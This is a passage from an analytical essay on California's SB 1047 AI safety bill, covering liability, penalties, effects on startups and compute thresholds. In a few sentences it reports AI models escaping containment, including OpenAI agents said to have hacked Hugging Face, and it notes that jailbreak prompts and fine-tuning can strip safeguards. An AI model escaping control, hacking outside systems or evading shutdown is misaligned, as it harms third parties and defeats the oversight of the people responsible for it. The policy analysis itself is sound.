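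The exercise barely brought the two groups closer. At the end, the median estimate was about 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best crux they found was whether independent testers would show that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By their own estimates, learning the answer would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap. Their estimates over a thousand years were much closer. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at about 40%, and the sceptical group put it at about 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, as it was between LeCun and Hinton.

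These figures cannot be applied to the dispute over SB 1047. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians do not describe experts in general. The question was also about the end of civilisation, while $500 million of damage could count as a critical harm under the bill. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.12% might well think a cyberattack causing that much damage was far more likely.

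The estimates do help with the narrower question of whether a gap that wide could, by itself, put two people on opposite sides of a bill. To test this with the inequality p × e × L > C, we can keep the illustrative cost of $150 million a year, spread each group's estimate evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, and value each of the eight billion lives lost at $10 million, which is in the range that US agencies use. If the rule removes 1% of the risk, its expected benefit is about $2 trillion a year on the worried group's estimate and about $12 billion on the sceptics', both far above the cost. On these assumptions, the sceptics should reject the rule only if they think it removes less than about 1/8,000 of the risk.

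Many people would reasonably refuse to reason this way, since the same arithmetic would justify almost any safety rule with even a slight effect. They object to how it weighs tiny chances of enormous losses, which is different from thinking the chance is low. Someone who accepts the arithmetic and still opposes the rule must think it is nearly useless or much more expensive than assumed, which is a disagreement about design.

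Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research and their responses to common arguments and objections. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts.

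That correlation does not show that unfamiliarity with the subject makes people less worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it than people who find it implausible. The correlation would also do little to explain the views of LeCun, who had been arguing about these ideas in public for years, or Lofgren's objections, which did not depend on them.

In its statement on the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority in research and 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Neither question was about SB 1047, so a researcher at OpenAI or Google could have held both views and still agreed with their employer that the bill was a mistake. The 73% figure does fit the case Wiener chose to make, because it measures concern about misuse.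 Field's respondents fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first camp could still have worried about who would use the tool, and the bill's provisions on weapons and cyberattacks addressed that concern.

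## Who should be liable, and when should the state be able to act?

Someone who sees AI as a tool and worries mainly about its users still has to decide how far the developer should be responsible for what those users do. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 disagreed about whether the developer or the user should be liable when a person misuses a model, how careful a developer has to be, and whether the state should be able to sue a developer before any harm has happened.

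Wiener maintained that his bill would add little liability. He argued that anyone harmed by a careless developer could already sue under ordinary law, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. Business opponents answered that the bill created new civil liability. Who was right depends on how courts would decide an ordinary lawsuit against an AI developer.

### A negligence case, step by step

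The victim would most likely sue for negligence under tort law, the largely judge-made rules that let injured people seek compensation. The victim would have to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the law compensates.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give an example of how this might work. A company releases a powerful model without carefully testing how people could misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage, and he could not have written it without the model.

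A company owes the ordinary duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including, in principle, the worm's victims. But judges can rule that no duty exists when they think liability would do more harm than good. Some courts have protected gun makers this way, even where misuse was foreseeable. A judge who feared that lawsuits would keep useful software off the market could protect AI developers in the same way.

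A court can decide whether the company breached its duty by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose that testing and a filter would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion worm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is $5 million, so leaving them out looks careless. Real cases rarely come with such numbers, and courts rely heavily on experts and on what other companies do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing frontier AI risks, argues that voluntary safety standards already have legal force for this reason. But a company is not excused just because its competitors were equally careless, since the test is whether its practice was reasonable.

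Causation is harder to prove. The criminal chose to release the worm, and a deliberate crime by someone else can break the legal chain between the developer and the injury. Courts now tend to find that it does so only if the crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that AI companies' own public warnings about misuse would count against the companies here, but they also say that courts sometimes bend the idea of foreseeability to reach the result they want. Many victims would also never find out that AI was involved in the attack, let alone which model.

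The law compensates property damage, such as the damage the worm caused, but it compensates purely financial losses and emotional distress much less readily. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, who may have no negligence claim even if the developer was careless. Financial losses like this could have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047 if they were large enough, because its clause on models acting with little supervision included "property loss".

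### What the bill would have added

SB 1047 covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled". Because of the words "materially enabled", a developer whose model had significantly helped an attacker could not disclaim responsibility under the bill by arguing that the attacker chose freely. The California Legislature did not define the term, but correcting an attacker's mistakes at each stage of growing a pathogen would presumably have counted, while polishing the email he used to order equipment presumably would not have.

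The phrase might also have covered cases where ordinary causation fails. Suppose an attacker got crucial information from one company's model but could have got the same information from a rival's. In a negligence suit, the developer could argue that the attack would have happened anyway. Under SB 1047, its model could still have materially enabled the harm. The exclusion for publicly accessible information would not have helped the developer, since it applied only to information available from sources other than covered models. To get a penalty after an attack, however, the Attorney General would have had to prove ordinary causation by showing that the violation itself, such as a skipped test, had caused the harm.

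The bill's four considerations for judging reasonable care would have guided the argument about breach. In the worm case, the Attorney General could have criticised the company's protocol for omitting misuse testing, and compared it unfavourably with those of rivals that ran such tests. The lack of test results would have been evidence that the company had not investigated its risks rigorously. The company might have answered that it had followed its protocol exactly, and the court would then have had to decide how much credit to give it for faithfully carrying out a bad plan. Courts already consider this kind of evidence in negligence cases. The larger change was that developers would have had to create it, because the bill required them to write protocols and keep records.

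Wiener was therefore right that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to them. Wiener's opponents were right that the bill would have added to that duty. Negligence law does not require a company to hire an auditor or report a safety incident, and nobody can sue for negligence over a reckless release that injures no one. It was also unsettled whether developers had to guard against criminals at all, and the answer could have differed from state to state.

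The bill would probably have strengthened private lawsuits too, although it gave victims no new right to sue. It left their existing remedies in place, and according to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the breach of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A victim who could show that a developer had violated SB 1047 would have needed little more to prove that the developer had breached its duty of care. Developers could not have used their terms of service to shift liability for violations to customers, because the bill voided any contract that did so.

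### What a violation could have cost

For a first violation, the bill capped the main penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average cloud prices at the time of training. The cap rose to 30% for each later violation. If the computing power cost $100 million, a company could have paid up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one, or $70 million for three.

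These penalties were small next to the harms the bill addressed. A $10 million penalty is 2% of the $500 million in damage that could count as a critical harm. A developer that saved $15 million by skipping a set of tests would have come out ahead even if it was certain to receive the maximum first penalty. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, objected that the maximum penalty depended on a model's training cost rather than its danger. Two models that cost the same to train would have had the same maximum even if one was a thousand times more dangerous.

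Most of the deterrence would have had to come from damages, which were uncapped. The Attorney General could have sought compensation for actual losses, as well as punitive damages, which California law reserves for malice, oppression or fraud. If a company had split itself into affiliates to avoid liability, a court could in some circumstances have made all of them pay.

The main penalty would have applied only if a developer's violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The injury did not have to be a critical harm, so a violation that hurt one person would have been enough. A few other violations, including retaliation against whistleblowers and a cluster operator's failure to check its customers, carried penalties even if they caused no harm. The operator would have paid up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for later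 ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

Under the final text, a developer that never published its protocol would have faced no penalty as long as nothing went wrong. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order it to publish, because the bill did not require harm for an injunction. The June version was nearly the reverse, since it required harm or an imminent threat for court orders and damages but not for the penalty, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary.

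### Ng's case for regulating applications

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the Google Brain research team, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, written after the Senate's vote in May, that lawmakers should judge each application of a technology by its own risks instead of regulating the technology itself. He distinguished a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb are applications of it. If motor makers had to pay whenever someone used a motor harmfully, he said, they would close down or make motors too feeble to be useful. There would be fewer guided bombs, but also no blenders or dialysis machines.

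Ng added that no one knows how to build a model that people cannot adapt for harmful uses. Users can remove the safety training from openly released models by fine-tuning them, and they regularly find prompts that defeat the safeguards on closed ones. Developers also feared liability for how customers deployed or modified their models, according to Fortune (2024).

The motor analogy misdescribes the bill in one respect. SB 1047 never imposed strict liability, which would make a manufacturer pay whenever anyone misused its product, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Even the version Ng was criticising let a developer comply by taking specified precautions. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the bill's certification rules on similar grounds, asking whether it was so terrible to make developers either vouch that they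 expected no serious harm or do their best to reduce it.

Tort law partly supports Ng's underlying argument, which is stronger than the analogy. Courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable when another company builds it into a defective product. Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks that if a university buys a model and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, the university should be liable for a wrong diagnosis, and the original developer normally should not.

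But SB 1047 was about harms for which there may be no responsible application maker to regulate. Building a biological weapon is already illegal, and anyone prepared to build one will not be put off by rules on how to use software. Harm can also happen before any application exists, if a thief steals a model's weights from the developer or a model escapes during testing. Ramakrishnan reported in 2026 that a misaligned model had escaped from a frontier AI company and caused mischief outside it, the first known case of its kind. Only the company could have prevented the escape.

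Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, gave its own answer to the motor analogy in a letter of 23 July 2024 to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker cannot realistically prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and to take reasonable measures against it.

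The strength of this answer depends on how well the safeguards work. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also monitor users and cut them off, which no motor maker can do. If determined attackers can get past every safeguard, reasonable care may require not releasing the most dangerous models, which is close to what Ng feared. This difficulty is greatest for openly released models. In one article, Brookings accused some of the bill's critics of misrepresenting it, but still treated the choice between regulating models and regulating applications as a genuine disagreement.

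### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, accepted Ng's premise that nobody knows how to make these models safe but drew the opposite conclusion. If nobody knows which precautions work, he argued, it will be extremely difficult to prove that a developer omitted one. A company could follow every known best practice, cause a catastrophe and owe nothing. Weil therefore wanted strict liability for harms caused by the unpredictability of frontier models. Tort law already applies this standard to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for safety measures that nobody has thought of yet.

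Weil answered the objection that this would discourage innovation by arguing that a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable after its developer pays for the harm. That holds only if the developer collects most of the benefits. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits, of which its developer earns $1 billion, and does $2 billion of harm. Society is $8 billion better off, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion, so it does not release the model. Ramakrishnan argues for negligence on these grounds, because it lets courts take the wider benefits into account. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into someone's cryptocurrency wallet, and doubts that any court would, or should, make the developer pay.

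Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's view that negligence cannot deal with unpredictable behaviour. A court can find that releasing a product was itself careless if the remaining danger was too great, as Pennsylvania's highest court held for a drug too harmful for anyone to use. On this view, a developer that says it could not have prevented its model's behaviour has given a reason why it should not have released the model.

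SB 1047 based liability on fault throughout, although its wording changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in August. The choice between fault and strict liability matters less when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, because victims then can't recover the full amount from the developer under either rule.

### Anthropic's case for deterrence

In its letter, Anthropic agreed with most of what the bill's supporters said about the danger. It wrote that models capable of catastrophic harm were likely in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. But it would not support the bill as it stood, mainly because of "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue or penalise a developer before any damage has occurred.

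Its reason was that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like. Anthropic had written the industry's first safety policy of this kind less than a year before. Its senior staff had spent months drafting it but still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. State officials with no experience of building such models might be wrong about what works, and companies would then have to follow ineffective rules instead of trying better ideas.

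Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety plan but letting them decide what went into it. If a flaw in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to produce, publish or carry out a plan, if it made materially false statements about the plan, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. Anthropic thought this should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could choose not to spend money on dangers they did not believe in but would risk liability if they were wrong.

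Anthropic had an obvious interest in writing its own rules, but its argument does not depend on that interest. Detailed rules can lock in bad practices, especially in a young field. Anthropic's proposal also left some room for early enforcement, since a company that promised a test and did not run it could have been taken to court before anyone was harmed. In August, Anthropic still had concerns about pre-harm enforcement in the bill's auditing rules and the Government Operations Agency's powers.

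### When the penalty comes too late

Compensation cannot undo mass casualties. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee had quoted a report in which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that waiting for concrete harms before regulating would almost certainly mean regulating too late. That warning was about when to pass a law. Once in force, a law can deter companies before anything goes wrong, as Anthropic intended, but it is unclear how well it would deter them when the damage could exceed everything they own.

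Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. Without precautions, the chance of this is 2%. The company can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows the cost of each regime plus the expected damage, first for the company, which can lose no more than $5 billion, and then for society.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected total for the company | Expected total for society |
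|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

If the company must pay for any catastrophe, whether or not it was careful, its cheapest choice is the basic regime, although society would be better off with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better because a careful company may owe nothing. This holds if courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, since the company can then spend $50 million and avoid liability, compared with a total of $60 million under the basic regime. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, being careful costs $200 million and the basic regime is again the cheapest choice. Damage to the company's reputation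 might change the calculation, but the threat of a lawsuit alone will not lead it to choose the comprehensive regime.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large to compensate. He would therefore make companies pay earlier, for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. If an accident carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, a court could add about $1 billion in punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. He would also require liability insurance. But someone would have to estimate the chance of the larger disaster, which Weil concedes is a formidable challenge, and a disaster may also come without a smaller accident first.

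Deterrence also depends on how large a company thinks the risk is. The honest sceptics Anthropic describes would take few precautions, and if they were wrong, most of the risk would fall on other people. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies most eager to release a model will tend to be those that think it safest, even if that belief is irrational. A legal duty to test applies to a company however safe it thinks its model is.

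Liability can discourage a company from finding out how dangerous its model is, because plaintiffs can use its test results against it. SB 1047's testing and record-keeping duties would have countered that incentive, and so would Anthropic's plan if companies had promised serious tests. Carissa Véliz, a technology ethicist whom Marcus quotes in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, complained that after the August amendments the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. She was largely right about penalties, but the final text still allowed injunctions before any harm had occurred, and penalties for imminent threats.

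### Lawsuits and proposals since 2024

Courts have since begun to test how far existing law applies, mostly in cases about chatbots and vulnerable users. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In another case, the family of Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI responded that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps, a defence that concerns whether it breached its duty of care. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

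These cases support Wiener's claim that developers could already face negligence suits. They are less relevant to a terrorist who deliberately misuses a model, where the argument about intervening crimes is much stronger. In 2025, California also passed AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under rules modelled on product liability.

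Other proposals would reduce liability in return for safety measures. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, should certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This would give companies more certainty than either SB 1047 or ordinary negligence law. But it would also give them less reason to do more than the certificate requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues raised this concern about such liability shields in 2024.

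### Which positions depend on the risk?

Anthropic's objection to the July bill was about design. The company expected dangerous models soon but thought the state should not prescribe how to prevent the danger. Its support for a narrower California law in 2025 fits this, since it praised that law for relying on disclosure instead of technical mandates.

Ng's position depends on the level of risk more than it first appears to. He stressed that AI has vastly more beneficial uses than harmful ones, but a single harmful use, such as engineering a pandemic, could outweigh a great many beneficial ones. His argument is strongest if the worst misuse is limited in scale, or if developers could do nothing to prevent it. The second condition is a claim about regulatory design, and he could hold it while accepting the danger.

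Weil wrote in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most objections to his proposals on strict liability came from people who doubted either catastrophic risk or the proposals' political chances. Ramakrishnan is a clear exception. He takes the possibility of a biological catastrophe seriously but rejects strict liability because of the effect it would have on useful models.

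Whether the state should act before harm occurs depends less on how likely a catastrophe is than on how large it could be. Google or Meta could pay for $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to prevent one, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Two people who both see a 1% chance of disaster can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the state should act early if one is thinking of a cyberattack and the other of a pandemic.

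Ramakrishnan's change of mind shows that a person's view of the danger can decide their answer to this question. In September 2024, days before the veto, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that lawmakers should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were emerging. He now wants law that requires developers to investigate and reduce their risks and empowers independent parties to check their work before anyone is harmed.

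## Would the bill have burdened innovation, and did it aim at the right models?

SB 1047 would have required developers to investigate a model before it harmed anyone, so it needed a way to decide which developers had that duty before anybody knew what the model could do. It relied on the number of operations a training run would take and the cost of the computing, both of which a developer knows at least roughly when planning the run. These numbers serve only as proxies for danger, chosen because developers who used more computing for training had usually got more capable models, and because few companies could afford that much computing. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had already set 10^26 operations as a threshold above which developers had to report to the federal government.

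Critics objected to these proxies for opposite reasons. Investors and startups feared that the bill would reach small companies, either immediately or as the thresholds changed. Others, eventually including Newsom, argued that it ignored small models that could be just as dangerous.

### How the two thresholds worked together

A new model was covered only if it met both thresholds, so the one that was harder to reach determined coverage. At 2024 prices, that was probably the operation count. A leading chip of the time could perform roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. If chips rented for $2 an hour, the training would cost about $139 million, well above the $100 million floor.

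As computing gets cheaper, however, the dollar floor becomes the harder test to meet. The table continues the same illustrative calculation, keeping the legal threshold at 10^26 operations.

| Price per operation | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest new model the bill could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 price | $139 million | 10^26 operations |
| Half the 2024 price | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 operations |
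| A quarter of the 2024 price | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 operations |

From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could therefore have exempted as many models as it liked by raising the operation count, but lowering the count would soon have had no effect because the floor would still have excluded cheaper models. In this example, the floor excludes every new model below 7.2 × 10^25 operations at the 2024 price, and every new model below 1.4 × 10^26 once the price has halved.

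Under the bill, the agency would have had to consider three things when it reset the computing threshold: similar federal thresholds, comments from academics, industry and the open-source community, and the computing used to train covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. The last item concerned only models that the bill already covered. The agency would have had to find evidence that a smaller model was dangerous in some other way, for example through its general duty to keep up with the scientific literature.

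### The case that startups would suffer

In June 2024 Y Combinator, a firm that funds early-stage startups, sent lawmakers a letter opposing the bill. More than 140 AI companies signed it, including some in healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. They feared that the bill could "inadvertently threaten the vibrancy of California's technology economy and undermine competition", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Like Andrew Ng, they thought that users, not developers, should be responsible for misuse. Critics quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) argued that even a few startups moving to other states could hurt California's finances, because the state had a budget deficit and relied heavily on taxing capital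 gains.

Wiener replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July, in a letter on the website SafeSecureAI (2024). Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, because the draft made them certify facts under penalty of perjury. Wiener called this a scare tactic, writing that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that the bill did not apply to startups. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, answered on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Two weeks later Wiener dropped the perjury penalty, which removed Y Combinator's objection about jail.

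The bill's text mostly supports Wiener's claim about startups, and so do figures from one of his opponents, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which lobbies for investors in young companies. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) reports that over 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020. That averages about $38 million each to cover all their expenses for more than four years. The bill applied to a new model only if the computing for that one model cost more than $100 million. A few companies had raised billions, so the average for the rest was even lower.

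Still, the bill would have covered a young company that raised enough to train a $100 million model, and that may be the kind of company that could challenge Google or OpenAI. Wiener's statement seems true of nearly all the companies that signed Y Combinator's letter, judging by what such companies do, but it was not true of every company an investor might call a startup.

The number of opposition letters is also weaker evidence than it seems of how many people had studied the bill. The NVCA told Wiener that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which dealt with an earlier draft, contains the same phrase. Lobbyists often share text, and a shared sentence may still be true, but these are not two independent forecasts of the economic damage.

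### Thresholds that shift

A startup below the bill's threshold in 2024 might reasonably have worried about crossing it by 2028. The law firm Orrick described the general problem with fixed compute thresholds in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), its guide to SB 53, the narrower law California passed that year. As computing improves and investment continues, more models will cross such a threshold, so a law written for a few large companies may gradually cover many.

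SB 1047's spending threshold would have largely shielded startups that developed new models. Even if the agency had cut the threshold for computing operations almost to zero, a startup would have had no duties as the developer of a new model until it spent $100 million on computing for that model.

The fear was better founded for startups that fine-tune other companies' models. At the 2024 price assumed above, reaching the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so a well-funded startup that spent, say, $15 million would have fallen below it. But the agency could have lowered this threshold too, and the minimum spending for a fine-tuned model to be covered was only $10 million. If the agency had lowered the threshold enough, the startup's model would have changed from a derivative, for which the original developer had to take reasonable care, to a covered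 model for which the startup owed all the duties. Wiener could have replied that a company spending that much to change a very powerful model ought to check what it has made. That is a fair argument, but it is different from saying that the bill did not apply to startups.

### Costs that reach startups through large models

Most AI startups do not train large models. They pay a developer such as OpenAI for access to one, or download one that its developer has published, and build a product on it. A rule that covers only the model's developer can therefore still affect these startups.

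The simplest way the bill could have burdened startups is by raising the price of access to models. If a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue spent $10 million a year complying with the bill and passed on the whole cost, its prices would rise by 2%. A startup that spends $200,000 a year on access would then pay another $4,000. That would be unwelcome but would hardly put the startup out of business, and competition between developers might keep some of the increase from reaching customers.

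Restrictions on access could do more damage. A cautious developer might delay a release, or stop customers from fine-tuning a model because it could not predict what they would do with it. According to Fortune, opponents complained that the bill's language was too vague and left developers unsure how to comply. Such uncertainty can lead a company to refuse uses that a court would have found acceptable, leaving startups that depend on those uses without a product to sell. It is hard to estimate how often this would have happened, because it depends on how cautious the developers' lawyers would have been.

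On the other hand, the bill's ban on contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers would have protected startups. Without that rule, a large company could require a startup to accept liability for a disaster in exchange for access to its model, and few startups have the bargaining power to refuse.

### What compliance might have cost

The investors' most impressive figures, such as the $159 billion raised by startups, measure the size of the industry, not the cost of complying with the bill. Estimating the harm from the bill would require knowing how much investment it would have driven away. The NVCA's members also had a financial stake in the question, since their returns depend on the value of the companies they fund.

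Anthropic's senior staff had spent months on the company's own safety policy, which provides a starting point for a rough estimate of the direct cost. If ten such people, each costing $1 million a year, spent half a year on a protocol, that would cost $5 million. If testing, an audit and record-keeping added another $5 million, the total would be $10 million, or 10% of the computing cost of the cheapest covered model. These assumptions are illustrative, and a company that already tested its models would have had to add much less.

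Much of this cost would be about the same for a large model as for a small one. For a model with a $1 billion computing bill, $10 million is 1%. Those who argued that the bill would favour the biggest companies had a point about firms just above the threshold. Such firms could also have avoided the duties by training slightly smaller models. A developer planning a $104 million run could have cut it to $99 million, saving on computing and compliance, probably without losing much capability. A company planning a $500 million run would have had little reason to cut it that far. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a similar worry about SB 53's thresholds, which some observers call a "regulatory cliff".

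### Can a small model be as dangerous as a large one?

One reason small models can be dangerous is that some are specialised. A model trained only on genetic sequences may use a tiny fraction of the computing power that a chatbot needs, but it could still be more useful to someone designing a pathogen. Biden's executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. SB 1047 had no such provision, and its dollar floor would have prevented the agency from adding one that worked.

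The other reason is that better training methods let developers reach the same level of capability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered. This was only a forecast when the Assembly committee's staff raised it in 2024.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer. Companies usually keep such figures secret, and outsiders had generally guessed too high.

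What the disclosure means for SB 1047 depends partly on what counts as training. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. Under SB 53, the count includes pretraining and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 1047 used only the phrase "trained using", and defined fine-tuning separately as a change to an already trained model, so a developer might have argued that its own later training did not count towards the 10^26 threshold.

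The ambiguity makes no difference for these Claude models. The forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had clarified that the company's figures include the later stages of training. If the total is under 10^26, any part of it is too. If SB 1047 had been in force in 2026, it would not have covered most of that year's Claude models, even on the broadest reading of its text.

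From January 2027 the agency could have lowered the operation threshold, but the dollar floor would have limited the effect. At the 2024 price used earlier, training a model with half of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, which is below the floor, and it would cost less if prices fell. The bill would not have covered that model even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25.

The bill would still have covered some of the most powerful models. Replying to backslashN, another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train. He also estimated that, with training methods introduced in 2026, 10^26 operations could produce a model as capable as one that had previously taken 3 × 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but they illustrate how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date. A developer with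 even one covered model would also have had to give its employees the bill's whistleblower protections, which extended to warnings about models below the thresholds.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener thought Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. But McCandlish blamed SB 53's reliance on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. If he is right, SB 1047 would probably have missed the incident too, since it used the same threshold and added a minimum training cost.

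### An argument for which law?

The small-model objection is right that SB 1047 would have missed some dangerous models, but it does not follow that California should have had no law. Someone who opposed the bill only because it missed those models should have preferred a law with a lower threshold, or one aimed at particular capabilities. They could consistently have rejected the bill as it stood only if they thought that its false reassurance would do more harm than its protection would do good, or that passing it would make a better law less likely.

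Anthropic concluded that more models should be covered. It had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and from June 2026 it proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believed that the company trained its models more efficiently and so had more of them between the two thresholds. That claim also promotes Anthropic's efficiency, but the company was at least willing to have more of its own models regulated. In November 2026 a state report went further and recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

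This objection conflicts with the startups' complaint. Y Combinator's signatories wanted fewer duties for small developers, while covering small models would have meant more. Different opponents raised the two objections, so neither group was necessarily inconsistent, but no single amendment to the thresholds could have satisfied both. Wiener had moved toward the startups' position by adding the $100 million floor and dropping the April draft's clause on models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. That clause might well have covered the efficient Claude models of 2026. The changes let a startup tell with some confidence that the bill did not apply to it, but they also meant that the bill could miss capable models.

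### Other ways to draw the line

A legislature could choose developers or models by several other tests, and each has its own gap.

| Test | When the developer knows the answer | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models and specialised ones |
| Training cost | Before training, by estimate | More and more models as computing gets cheaper |
| Company revenue | From last year's accounts | Well-funded laboratories with few sales |
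| Capability | After training and testing | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |
| Use | When someone deploys the model | Criminals, theft and escapes during testing |

Of these, a capability test is the most closely tied to the harm the bill was meant to prevent. But SB 1047 required protection against theft and a way to shut the model down before training began, and a test of the finished model comes too late to trigger those duties. A revenue test, which SB 53 combines with its compute threshold, directly spares small companies, whether or not their models are dangerous. Rules on use, which Ng preferred, suit a medical product or a hiring tool better than a terrorist's weapon.

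SB 1047 also counted arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers equally when measuring compute, although chips do 8-bit arithmetic faster and less precisely. Nesov puts the difference in speed at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with about two on older ones. Two developers who spent the same amount on the same chips could therefore report very different compute totals if one used 8-bit arithmetic and the other used 16-bit.

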